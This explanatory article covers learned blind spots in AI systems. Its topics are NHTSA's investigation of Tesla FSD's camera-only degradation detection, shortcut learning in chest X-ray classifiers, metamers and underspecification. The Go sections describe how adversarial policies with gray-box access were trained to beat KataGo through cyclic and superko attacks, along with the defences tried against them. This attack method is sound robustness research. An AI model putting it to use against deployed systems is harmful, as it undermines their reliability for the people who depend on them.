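A sensor of another type makes the check easier. If a radar detects a vehicle 60 metres ahead and the camera system finds nothing there, one of them must be wrong, and the car can slow down without first determining which. Extra cameras help when dirt covers a single lens, but they help much less in fog, which affects them all.

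### The Tesla investigation

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether degradation detection fails in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. FSD is a driver-assistance system that drives the car while a person supervises and remains responsible. It perceives the road through cameras alone.

Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, and company engineers reportedly advised against it. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued that radar added more noise than useful signal. In messages quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), he conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed. His argument about noise is consistent with the formula, because a trained model may fail to ignore an unhelpful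 sensor that an ideal model could ignore.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), it listed four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one in which a Tesla killed a pedestrian. By March 2026 it had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. It learned of seven from mandatory manufacturer crash reports or the press, and of the other two from Tesla.

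The agency published its findings on March 18, 2026, in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, which closed the preliminary evaluation. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

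Tesla introduced a degradation detection system when it switched to using only cameras. Tesla started work on an update on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it.

This is a weak claim, since "affected" doesn't mean "prevented", but it helps identify the kind of blind spot involved. If the update changed only how software interprets the images, it could help only where the images contained some trace of the problem. In those three crashes, then, the old detector probably missed information it had received, because of either a learned blind spot or a badly chosen threshold. The other six are harder to interpret because the images may have held no usable trace, the new detector may also have missed a trace that was there,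 or an earlier warning may have made no difference.

On the same day in March, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Sriram and Shepardson of Reuters describe as a required step before the agency can seek a recall. A second NHTSA document with the same title raises the number of vehicles from 2.4 million to about 3.2 million and adds six recent incidents that may be related. In it, NHTSA extends its concern to Tesla's updated version of the detector, although the agency did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

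### "Radar Saves Us"

In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests. One of them, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had submitted earlier. The agency wrote that the document appeared particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only perception. It asked for related internal messages, technical reports and test records, and for an explanation of how the document relates to any design changes.

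The document is not public. Electrek, which has criticised Tesla's camera-only approach for years, considers it almost certain that the document contains an analysis in which radar detects what cameras miss. Electrek may be right, but it is guessing from the title. The document could also describe a single incident, or a proposal that later tests did not support.

Other requests address the problem of a shared channel more directly. NHTSA asks what part cameras and other sensors played in each version of FSD since 2020, and which visibility conditions the system cannot recognise. For two versions of the detector, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", it wants the number of training examples with fog, glare or dust, the counts of missed problems and false warnings, and the threshold. In a separate request, it asks what Tesla changed to reduce false detections and the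 needless braking that follows them, and whether the system then missed more real problems.

The agency also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in a 2024 update. Even a detector that works perfectly may not protect anyone if the driver doesn't notice its alert.

### Tesla's response

Tesla's most specific public answer is about glare. In April 2025 it told investors it had developed "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the degradation glare causes in its cameras. NHTSA has asked for a technical description and test results.

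The name suggests that the model uses the sensor's raw light measurements instead of a processed image. If so, it could remove part of the blind spot. For example, if a sensor distinguishes 4,096 levels of brightness and the processed image has only 256, processing merges about 16 levels into one. A car that differs from the glare around it by a few raw levels could then be lost in the processed image but still be present in the raw data.

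Raw data can't recover light that never reached the sensor, or detail in pixels that have hit their maximum. For the black car in fog, finer measurement extends the detection range slightly at best. At 200 metres the car differs from its background by fewer than two levels out of 4,096, which random variation in the light could easily hide, and at 300 metres by a small fraction of one level. Tesla's claim was about glare, while the investigation also covers fog and dust.

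Tesla went further in another public statement, writing that FSD can drive in "whiteout conditions". Musk wrote that it can operate in all conditions, in reply to a video post that said it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. NHTSA has asked whether these statements imply more capability than the system has. According to Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*, however, Musk has acknowledged that the cameras struggle to identify small animals on dark roads.

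Late in 2026, Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD, which is meant to adapt better to bad weather. The company claims a 25-fold improvement in the rate of safety-critical situations that require the driver to intervene, but Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı* notes that it has not explained how it calculated this figure.

Tesla asked for more time to answer eight of the 24 requests, including those on "Radar Saves Us" and photon counting. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for those eight from August 12 to September 23. Outsiders may learn little from the answers. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* counted 55 documents on the agency's investigation page, and nearly all were fully redacted or were requests from Tesla for redaction.

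Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still open in mid-October 2026, and no recall or closure appears to have followed by December. The lack of a decision is little indication of the likely outcome, because NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. For this investigation, that would mean by September 2027.

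### What nine crashes can show

Opening an investigation does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect, and even an upgraded investigation can end without a recall. NHTSA separately investigated sudden slowdowns in Tesla cars. Complaints had risen after Tesla switched to cameras alone, but also after it announced a recall over unexpected braking. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) reports that the agency closed the case after software updates, citing a fall in incidents and the low hazard to drivers and passengers.

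Nine crashes also don't give a crash rate. They would mean one crash every 1.1 million miles if FSD had covered 10 million miles in poor visibility, but one every 111 million if it had covered a billion. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, but the figures will not separate foggy miles from clear ones, and the fatal crash happened before then. The count may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting.

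A crash rate would still need a baseline, because human drivers also crash in fog and glare. Drivers using FSD may switch it off when visibility gets bad, which would make its record look better than it is. The public documents also don't establish that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

It is also unclear how many of these failures came from the sensor. Most of the published descriptions fit equally well with cameras that could not see the vehicle ahead or software that missed what the cameras recorded. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the available video of each crash, which NHTSA staff could use to check whether a person can pick out the vehicle ahead.

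## Why does a model miss what its input shows?

If a person can see a stopped car in the recorded video that the driving system missed, the cameras captured the car and the system's blind spot is learned. Medical imaging provides better evidence than road crashes of how models learn such blind spots, because radiologists can re-examine the same X-rays to check what was visible.

### Shortcuts

Training adjusts a model to make fewer errors on labelled examples. Any feature that predicts the label helps, even if it has nothing to do with why the label is correct. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many of deep learning's known problems are symptoms of shortcut learning, and that biological learners may have the same tendency.

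Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana, and trained a neural network on images from the first two. The model's area under the curve, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect ranking, was 0.931 on new images from NIH and Mount Sinai and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

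Most of the explanation lies in the difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and only 1.2% of the NIH images, so a rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image scores 0.861 without using any information about the lungs. Networks can easily tell the hospitals apart. One that Zech and colleagues trained to do so correctly identified more than 99.9% of the images from each hospital, partly from the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right.

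Identifying the source doesn't help when all the images come from one hospital. Under that condition, the pneumonia network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, so its 0.815 in Indiana was no worse. Its original test score had overstated how well it could read lungs, and that ability probably didn't decline in Indiana.

The researchers then set the pneumonia rates themselves. Each new training set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall rate of 5%, divided between the hospitals in different ways:

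| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | Score at the same two hospitals | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospitals used for training had equal rates of pneumonia, the source of an image carried no information about the disease, and the network's score held up in Indiana. When the rates differed, the network scored higher at the training hospitals and lower in Indiana, which was new to it. The lower Indiana scores suggest that using an image's source as a shortcut also kept the network from learning some real signs of pneumonia. This is less certain, because the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia and the margins of error are wide.

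Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups built detectors from data with an even worse version of this flaw. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) built detectors the same way to see what they learn. The positive examples were 408 X-rays from scientific publications and websites, and the negatives were 112,120 X-rays from NIH, so any systematic difference between the two collections predicted the label perfectly. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first collection, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

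To check what the networks relied on, the researchers swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image, leaving the lungs unchanged. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely changed the odds as much. The exact factors mean little because they come from one pair of images, but the swap directly tests whether the markers cause the prediction to change.

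A shortcut can also work at a new hospital, so a good score there is weaker reassurance than it seems. If men test positive more often than women at both hospitals, a network can gain accuracy at both by recognising a patient's sex. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks recognise sex well at unfamiliar hospitals, and they concluded that signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their detectors' performance.

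### What an average hides

Shortcuts do the most damage when they are missing in the patients who most need a diagnosis. For example, a pneumothorax is a collapsed lung caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on an X-ray. A model that relies on the drain to detect a pneumothorax can miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

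Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network trained on the NIH images. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain, and then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as with or without one. The network scored 0.87 overall, 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without. Since 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall score mostly reflected performance on patients already being treated, not on untreated patients, for whom a pneumothorax can be fatal.

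Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use "hidden stratification" for this situation, in which a class contains a subgroup that nobody has labelled and the model does badly on it. Let $p$ be the subgroup's share of the images, $b$ the model's accuracy on it and $a$ its accuracy on everything else. Overall accuracy is

$$A = (1-p)\,a + p\,b.$$

If a model is right 95% of the time, except on a subgroup of 5% where it does no better than a coin toss, its overall accuracy is $A = 0.95 \times 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.50 = 0.9275$. The subgroup lowers accuracy by only 2.25 percentage points. A model with a reported accuracy of 95% could therefore be right for 97.4% of most patients and 50% of the rest. In a test set of 500 images, the subgroup would consist of 25 images, and chance alone can shift a score of 95% by about two points either way, so a drop of this size would hardly stand out.

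A model can do worse on a hidden subgroup even if it hasn't learned a shortcut. A hip-fracture detector with a near-perfect score of 0.994 found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which made up 6% of the total.

The drain result may also arise partly because untreated pneumothoraces are smaller or harder to see. But *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) offers evidence that networks do use the drain. Earlier studies had found that pneumothorax detectors perform differently for men and women, and drains are not equally common in the two groups. When the data were balanced so that drains were equally common, the study no longer found a significant difference between the sexes, so the drain shortcut had produced much of the apparent demographic bias.

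Some of the failure may also come from the input instead of the model. Zech and colleagues shrank their X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels, as is common, and they warn that this removes findings radiologists need and can make a network depend more on shortcuts. If shrinking erases the faint edge of a collapsed lung but leaves the drain visible, the loss of detail in the input has contributed to the model's learned reliance on the drain.

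Chest drains remain a standard test case, for instance in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), but they could become one only after someone noticed them. Hospitals usually compare a model's results across recorded attributes such as age and sex. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this misses subgroups that arise from how a machine acquired or processed the image, because clinical records don't contain that information. Automated searches for subgroups where a model performs poorly are meant to find what these comparisons miss.

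### Ignoring too much

A classifier has excessive invariance when it ignores differences that people consider important.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, found a way to make this visible. Metamers are physically different inputs that a system treats as the same. To make one for a network, the researchers show it a natural image $x$ and record the activations $h_k(x)$, the numbers that come out of its $k$-th stage. They start again from an image of random noise, $x'$, and repeatedly adjust its pixels to reduce

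$$\frac{\lVert h_k(x') - h_k(x)\rVert}{\lVert h_k(x)\rVert},$$

while leaving the network itself unchanged. When the two sets of activations nearly match, so do those of all later stages, because these receive nothing except the output of stage $k$. The researchers also checked that the network gave both images the same label.

They then asked people to sort the metamers into 16 categories. Metamers matched at an early stage looked much like the original photograph. Those matched at the last stages mostly looked like noise, and people's accuracy fell almost to chance, although the networks recognised them just as accurately as the originals. All ten standard vision networks in the main experiments showed this pattern, including five trained on larger datasets. Two networks for recognising spoken words behaved the same way, and people heard their late-stage metamers as noise.

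Other networks also usually failed to recognise the metamers. So each network had learned to ignore many things that people and other networks don't, even though the task didn't require it.

A later stage can't recover information that an earlier stage lost. If a frozen backbone gives two images the same features, the head must give them the same label, no matter how good its training data is.

A metamer is roughly the reverse of an adversarial example, because the model's answer stays the same despite a difference that is obvious to people. Fixing one problem doesn't reliably fix the other. Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise, but those generated from a model's late stages remained harder to recognise than natural images. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, greater resistance to attack did not significantly predict more recognisable metamers.

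A late-stage metamer is an artificial image that no camera on a road or in a hospital would produce. It shows that the network ignores much of its input, but not that it will confuse two real scenes. The networks tested date from 2023 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current ones. Later work such as *MAME* uses feedback from human observers to search for metamers, which could show more precisely where people and models differ.

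An older experiment, in *The Elephant in the Room* (Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos, 2018), used recognisable objects. An elephant was cut from one photograph and pasted at different places in a picture of a living room. The detector had been trained to recognise elephants, but it missed this one at many positions and labelled it a chair at one. It also stopped reporting a cup and a book, and changed its label for a chair to "couch".

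Overlooking an elephant seems to be a case of excessive invariance. Losing the cup is closer to the opposite problem, since the detector's answer about one object depended on pixels that belonged to another. In one test, a detector labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. It recognised the cat once the researchers blacked out everything else. When they then filled the area outside the cat's box with random noise, it called the cat a dog.

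Pasting an object into an image disrupts detection more often when it covers part of an original object. Across 29 images, and by a fairly loose standard, pasting changed the detection of the original objects at 20.6% of all positions, but at only 4.5% of positions where it covered none of them. Rosenfeld and colleagues also acknowledge that pasted objects have unnaturally sharp edges and that the training photographs may never have shown an elephant near a book. They consider the second explanation weak, because no training set can contain every pair of objects and people manage without seeing every pair.

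### Equal scores, different failures

Zech's network had a reason to use its shortcut, which was that recognising the hospital improved its test score. Often there isn't even that much of a reason. Let $c$ be 1 if an X-ray shows a collapsed lung and $d$ be 1 if it shows a drain, and suppose the two always occur together in the training and test data. A model computes the score

$$s = (1-\alpha)\,c + \alpha\,d.$$

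Since $c = d$ in all the data, $s$ equals $c$ for every value of $\alpha$, so every such model fits the data equally well and gets a perfect test result. For an untreated patient, $c = 1$ and $d = 0$, so the score is $1-\alpha$. A model with $\alpha = 0$ detects the collapse, and a model with $\alpha = 1$ misses it completely.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models with equally good test results. To see whether this matters in practice, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the initial weights. They did something similar with BiT, a larger classifier that had already learned from a much bigger image collection, and fine-tuned 30 copies of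 it. Then they tested all the copies on ordinary and on distorted photographs. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points:

| Classifier | Ordinary photographs | Pixelated | Altered contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% (0.1) | 19.7% (2.4) | 9.1% (0.8) |
| BiT | 86.2% (0.1) | 55.5% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |

The copies scored almost the same on ordinary photographs. On distorted ones, their scores varied roughly 8 to 24 times as much, and a copy's score on ordinary photographs did little to predict how well it would handle distortion. An engineer who trains one network and tests it only on ordinary photographs therefore learns little about how it will handle distorted ones.

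Medical models behaved similarly. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies disagreed more about images from a camera type missing from the training data than about the standard test images. Copies of a skin-disease classifier also varied in accuracy for one skin type by more than chance would easily explain, though the researchers treat that result as exploratory.

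This kind of failure is in one way easier to fix than the one Zech found. Removing a shortcut that raises the test score lowers the score. But if equally accurate models that rely on better cues already exist, a designer only needs a way to select them, such as testing on inputs from an unfamiliar camera.

### Is the single task to blame?

A narrow task plausibly makes shortcuts worse. If a network only has to predict one yes-or-no label, and detecting the drain is enough to do that, training doesn't push it to use the rest of the image. A model that also has to describe the drain and the lung separately can't treat them as the same thing so easily.

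Some results fit this idea. BiT, with its broader training, did far better than ResNet-50 on distorted photographs, although it was also a larger network. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a generative model that adds a chosen disease to a healthy X-ray, which lets researchers check whether a diagnostic model's other predictions stay the same. Of the diagnostic models in that study, the one that relied least on shortcuts was Ark+, a foundation model (a large model pretrained for many uses).

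But Ark+ still relied on shortcuts. Adding a lung mass to an image raised its predictions for every other condition. ElixrB, another foundation model, showed strong shortcut learning for all the conditions tested, while a model trained only on NIH images showed less, so the breadth of a model's training doesn't predict its reliance on shortcuts very well. The test is imperfect because the generator used to edit the images might accidentally add faint signs of a second disease, but the researchers concluded that every model they tested probably used shortcuts.

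The chest-drain problem has also turned up in models that learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' written reports, a much richer source than a list of labels. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six of these models on two groups, one in which every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain and one in which none did. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, five of the models scored between 0.09 and 0.30 higher on the group with drains. According to the abstract, all six did worse without drains, but in the detailed results CXR-CLIP did not. This is not very reassuring, because CXR-CLIP was slightly worse than guessing at detecting pneumothorax on another dataset.

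Average accuracy also appears to hide failures in general-purpose models. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested general-purpose and medically adapted models that take images and text, and reports that performance collapses on particular findings despite acceptable overall accuracy. The main result held on a dataset in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax, so faulty labels are a less likely explanation.

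These studies show that broad training doesn't eliminate the problem, but they don't isolate the effect of the task, because the models also differ in size and data. DeGrave and colleagues came closer to isolating it by comparing their main networks, which predicted 15 conditions at once, with versions trained on a simpler single-label scheme. Performance fell about as much for both at new hospitals. Feather and colleagues also found unrecognisable metamers in networks that had learned their features without labels, by treating different crops of one photograph as similar.

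The composition of the data seems to be a bigger cause than the number of tasks. Zech's network had the same task in every row of the table above, but its shortcut disappeared when the two hospitals had equal rates of pneumonia. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites a comparison across four chest X-ray collections in which no network design was consistently robust and most failures were attributed to the datasets.

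*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* compared datasets for the same task. Its "detectives" are networks built to respond only to one possible shortcut, such as image sharpness. If a detective can separate COVID-19 cases from the others, the shortcut is present in the data. Detectives for sharpness and contrast succeeded on COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists, but failed on three collections assembled by medical professionals. The method can rule out only the shortcuts someone thought to test. DeGrave's Spanish networks had trained on an earlier dataset that combined X-rays from one of those three sources with X-rays from another collection, and they still failed elsewhere.

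## What did the attacks on Go programs show?

A Go program receives the whole board, without noise, along with the rules in force, so its mistakes can't come from a faulty sensor. If a strong program makes a mistake that a beginner would avoid, it has a learned blind spot. This is harder to establish when a system misreads an X-ray or a road scene, because either the sensor or the model could be at fault, and it is often hard to tell which.

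In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program that a novice could beat. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, running at superhuman strength. The attack worked even though Go seems like an easy place to build a robust system, since an opponent can only place a stone or pass, and programs learn by playing against opponents that try to beat them.

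### Capture, groups and liberties

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move. Stones of the same colour connected along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty, then takes its stones off the board. A lone stone in the middle of an empty board has four liberties, so capturing it takes four moves.

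A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it, usually because it encloses two separate empty points. The opponent would have to fill both, but a stone placed on either would have no liberties. A dead group is still on the board but can't escape capture. The game ends when both players pass, and the score depends on how many points each player occupies or surrounds.

### How KataGo chooses a move

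KataGo combines a neural network with a tree search. For any position, the network estimates the chance of winning and assigns a probability to each possible next move. When it picks moves from those probabilities alone, without search, KataGo plays at about the level of a weak professional.

The search builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. It starts from the current position and walks down the tree. At each of KataGo's own turns it follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

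$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average estimated chance of winning over the positions already examined after that move, and $\pi(c)$ is the network's probability for the move. $S(c)$ is the number of positions examined after the move, $S$ is the number examined after all the moves together (plus the starting position), and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term favours moves with a high average estimate so far, and the second favours moves to which the network gives a high probability but which the search has hardly examined. On the opponent's turns, the search uses the same method to find the move that is worst for KataGo.

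When the walk reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the search updates the averages along the path. Each walk is called a visit. After a set number of visits, KataGo usually plays the move with the most visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at around 128 visits per move.

The network learned from games KataGo played against itself (self-play). Training adjusted its move probabilities to match the results of the search, and its estimate of the chance of winning to match who won. Search corrects many of the network's errors, but the same network evaluates almost every position in the search tree. If the network misjudges a certain kind of group, the search can find the error only by following a line of play until the group is close to capture.

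### Training an opponent as an attack

Wang and colleagues trained their attacker, a much smaller network than KataGo's, from random weights by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not to imitate it.

The attacker also uses tree search. An ordinary search in Go assumes that the opponent would play as the searching program does. The attacker's search instead queries KataGo's network at each of KataGo's turns and takes a reply from its output, so it plans against the moves KataGo tends to make, including its mistakes. This requires only gray-box access, in which the attacker can query the network without reading its weights. Anyone who downloads KataGo has at least this level of access.

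An untrained attacker would lose every game against the strongest version of KataGo and learn little. Training therefore began against early, weak versions and moved to a stronger one whenever the attacker won often enough. In the last stages, KataGo searched more and more, up to 131,072 visits per move.

The first attacker found a weakness in how KataGo passes. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo. KataGo passed while the attacker's stray stones were still in its territory, and under the scoring rules for computer Go, it got no points for territory that contained them. KataGo had trained under these rules, so the result seems to be more than a quirk of scoring, although human players would have agreed that the stray stones were dead and removed them.

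The researchers then added a rule to KataGo that stops it from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. The patch also introduced a smaller weakness. In some positions, whoever moves first loses stones, so the program should have passed, but the patch forced it to move.

A new round of training against the patched program produced a completely different attack, which also works on KataGo without the patch:

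| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The attacker used only 600 visits per move. More search helps KataGo, but it is not a practical defence because at ten million visits KataGo takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The win rate in the last row comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be about 12 percentage points higher or lower.

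Training this attacker took about 2,223 GPU-days, measured on Nvidia's V100 data-centre processor. Wang and colleagues estimate that this was 14.0% of the computing used to train KataGo. A version trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing already won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits.

The attacker's wins over KataGo are evidence of blind spots because the attacker is itself weak at Go. The researchers tested its strength by having weak players face it. A novice beat it with both colours, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It also played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server and ended up ranked roughly as a novice. The attacker was at a slight disadvantage in these games because its search predicted KataGo's replies instead of a person's, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better prediction would have changed the results much.

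### The cyclic attack

The attack gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then captures the ring. Wang and colleagues describe a typical game, in which KataGo had 1,600 visits per move and estimated its chance of winning at more than 90% before move 10. At move 20, the attacker began to build a small, dead-looking group in one quarter of the board. KataGo surrounded this group with a ring of stones. Starting at move 74, the attacker took more than 100 moves to surround the ring from the outside, leaving it with enemy stones on both sides.

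KataGo could have saved the ring at any time before move 189, and would then have won by a huge margin. Wang and colleagues think that even someone who had played Go for a few months might have found a rescue. KataGo played elsewhere until it could no longer avoid the capture.

In games like this one, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game. It collapses shortly before the capture, often only one move before, so it gives no useful warning.

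The delay also explains why search helps so little. In 25 sampled games that KataGo lost with 1,600 visits, the ring was on average 6.4 moves from capture when KataGo made its last losing mistake. In 25 games that it lost with ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. A search that tried ten moves at every turn would have to examine a million lines of six moves and a hundred million lines of eight. KataGo's search is far more selective than that, but under the formula above it gives few visits to a rescue that the network rates as unlikely. When Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move every time.

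People can carry out the attack too. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on the KGS Go server. The researcher won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would be almost certain to beat anyone.

The attack also works on other programs. With no further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low partly because the attacker's search was still predicting KataGo's moves. Human players have had more success, using the cyclic attack to beat both programs as well as FineArt and Sai. The weakness therefore extends beyond a single training run. Timbers and colleagues, whom Wang and colleagues cite, trained an attacker in a similar way against a copy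 of AlphaZero, whose training method KataGo follows. This attacker won 65% of games at 800 visits, although that copy of AlphaZero may not have been superhuman.

### Why a ring is hard to judge

David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that the network counts a ring's liberties more than once. KataGo's network is convolutional, which means that each layer combines the information at a point with that of nearby points, so information about a long group spreads along it step by step. In a group with open ends, a count of liberties can stop at the ends. In a ring, it can go round again. A ring with three liberties would seem to have six after a second lap and nine after a third, and a group with nine liberties is rarely in danger. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

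Wang and colleagues found some support for this. They made pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, so that the ring was closed in one and broken in the other. The best move and the safety of every group were the same in both positions, yet in two of the pairs many versions of KataGo evaluated them very differently. Closing the ring strongly changed a few of the 256 feature maps (grids of numbers covering the board) in layer 26 of the network. Later training on ring positions changed the same maps.

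This is good evidence that the closed loop itself causes the misjudgement, though it rests on only three pairs and one control. It doesn't show that the network counts liberties twice. The feature maps in layer 26 may just pass on an error from an earlier layer.

Rings are also rare in normal play, so self-play seldom corrects mistakes about them. Even when one appears, the opponent is another copy of KataGo with the same blind spot and is unlikely to exploit it.

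Wu had already fixed some other weaknesses by adding inputs. For example, Go programs often misjudge ladders. These are chases that zigzag across the board, often for dozens of moves, and their outcome can depend on a single stone on the far side. KataGo now has a hand-written routine that works out which stones a ladder would catch and gives the result to the network. The board already contained this information, so an extra input can fix a learned blind spot as well as a sensor blind spot. But a programmer can write such a routine only for a weakness that someone has noticed.

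### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against retrained attackers. They wanted a program that doesn't lose through mistakes a person would easily avoid, and that nobody can beat reliably with a small amount of computing. The full version of the paper, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), gives the cost of each attack as a share of the computing that went into the program under attack:

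| Defence | Attack | Cost | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | Original cyclic | 10% | 4,096 | 97% |
| Hand-made positions (December 2023) | Gift | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions (December 2023) | Retrained cyclic | 13% | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions (May 2024) | Retrained cyclic | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last attacker in the series | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
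| Nine rounds of training | New cyclic | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

The first row gives 10% where Wang and colleagues had 14.0%, because the later estimate of KataGo's own training cost is higher.

In December 2022, Wu began defending KataGo by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions he had picked by hand from the attack. That share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 400 games against a new KataGo network that used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against defended networks, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

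The defence did increase the compute needed for an attack. Wang and colleagues guessed from the shape of the training curve that winning 90% of games against this network would take about 10,000 GPU-days, compared with about 1,200 for a 94% win rate against the undefended one. That guess may have been too high, because Tseng and colleagues later trained an attacker that won 75% of games at 4,096 visits against a newer network, using about 3,700 GPU-days in total.

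They also found an attack that relies on the superko rule rather than on rings. The rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position. KataGo has a single stone in danger and adds a second one next to it. The attacker captures both with one stone. KataGo could normally capture that stone in return, but doing so would recreate the position from before it added the second stone, so the rule forbids it. KataGo gets nothing for the two stones, and the attacker arranges the board so that capturing them also saves one of the attacker's dead groups.

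This "gift" attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, well above the 64 at which that network becomes superhuman. It was much less effective when KataGo searched more. KataGo would have gained nothing from the gift even without the superko rule, and the network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids, so this blind spot is also learned. A person can avoid the trap by not offering the stones.

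Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the gift attacker's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0%, and the cyclic attacker's from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic attacker, which built larger, longer rings and won 56% of games against the May 2024 network even at 65,536 visits.

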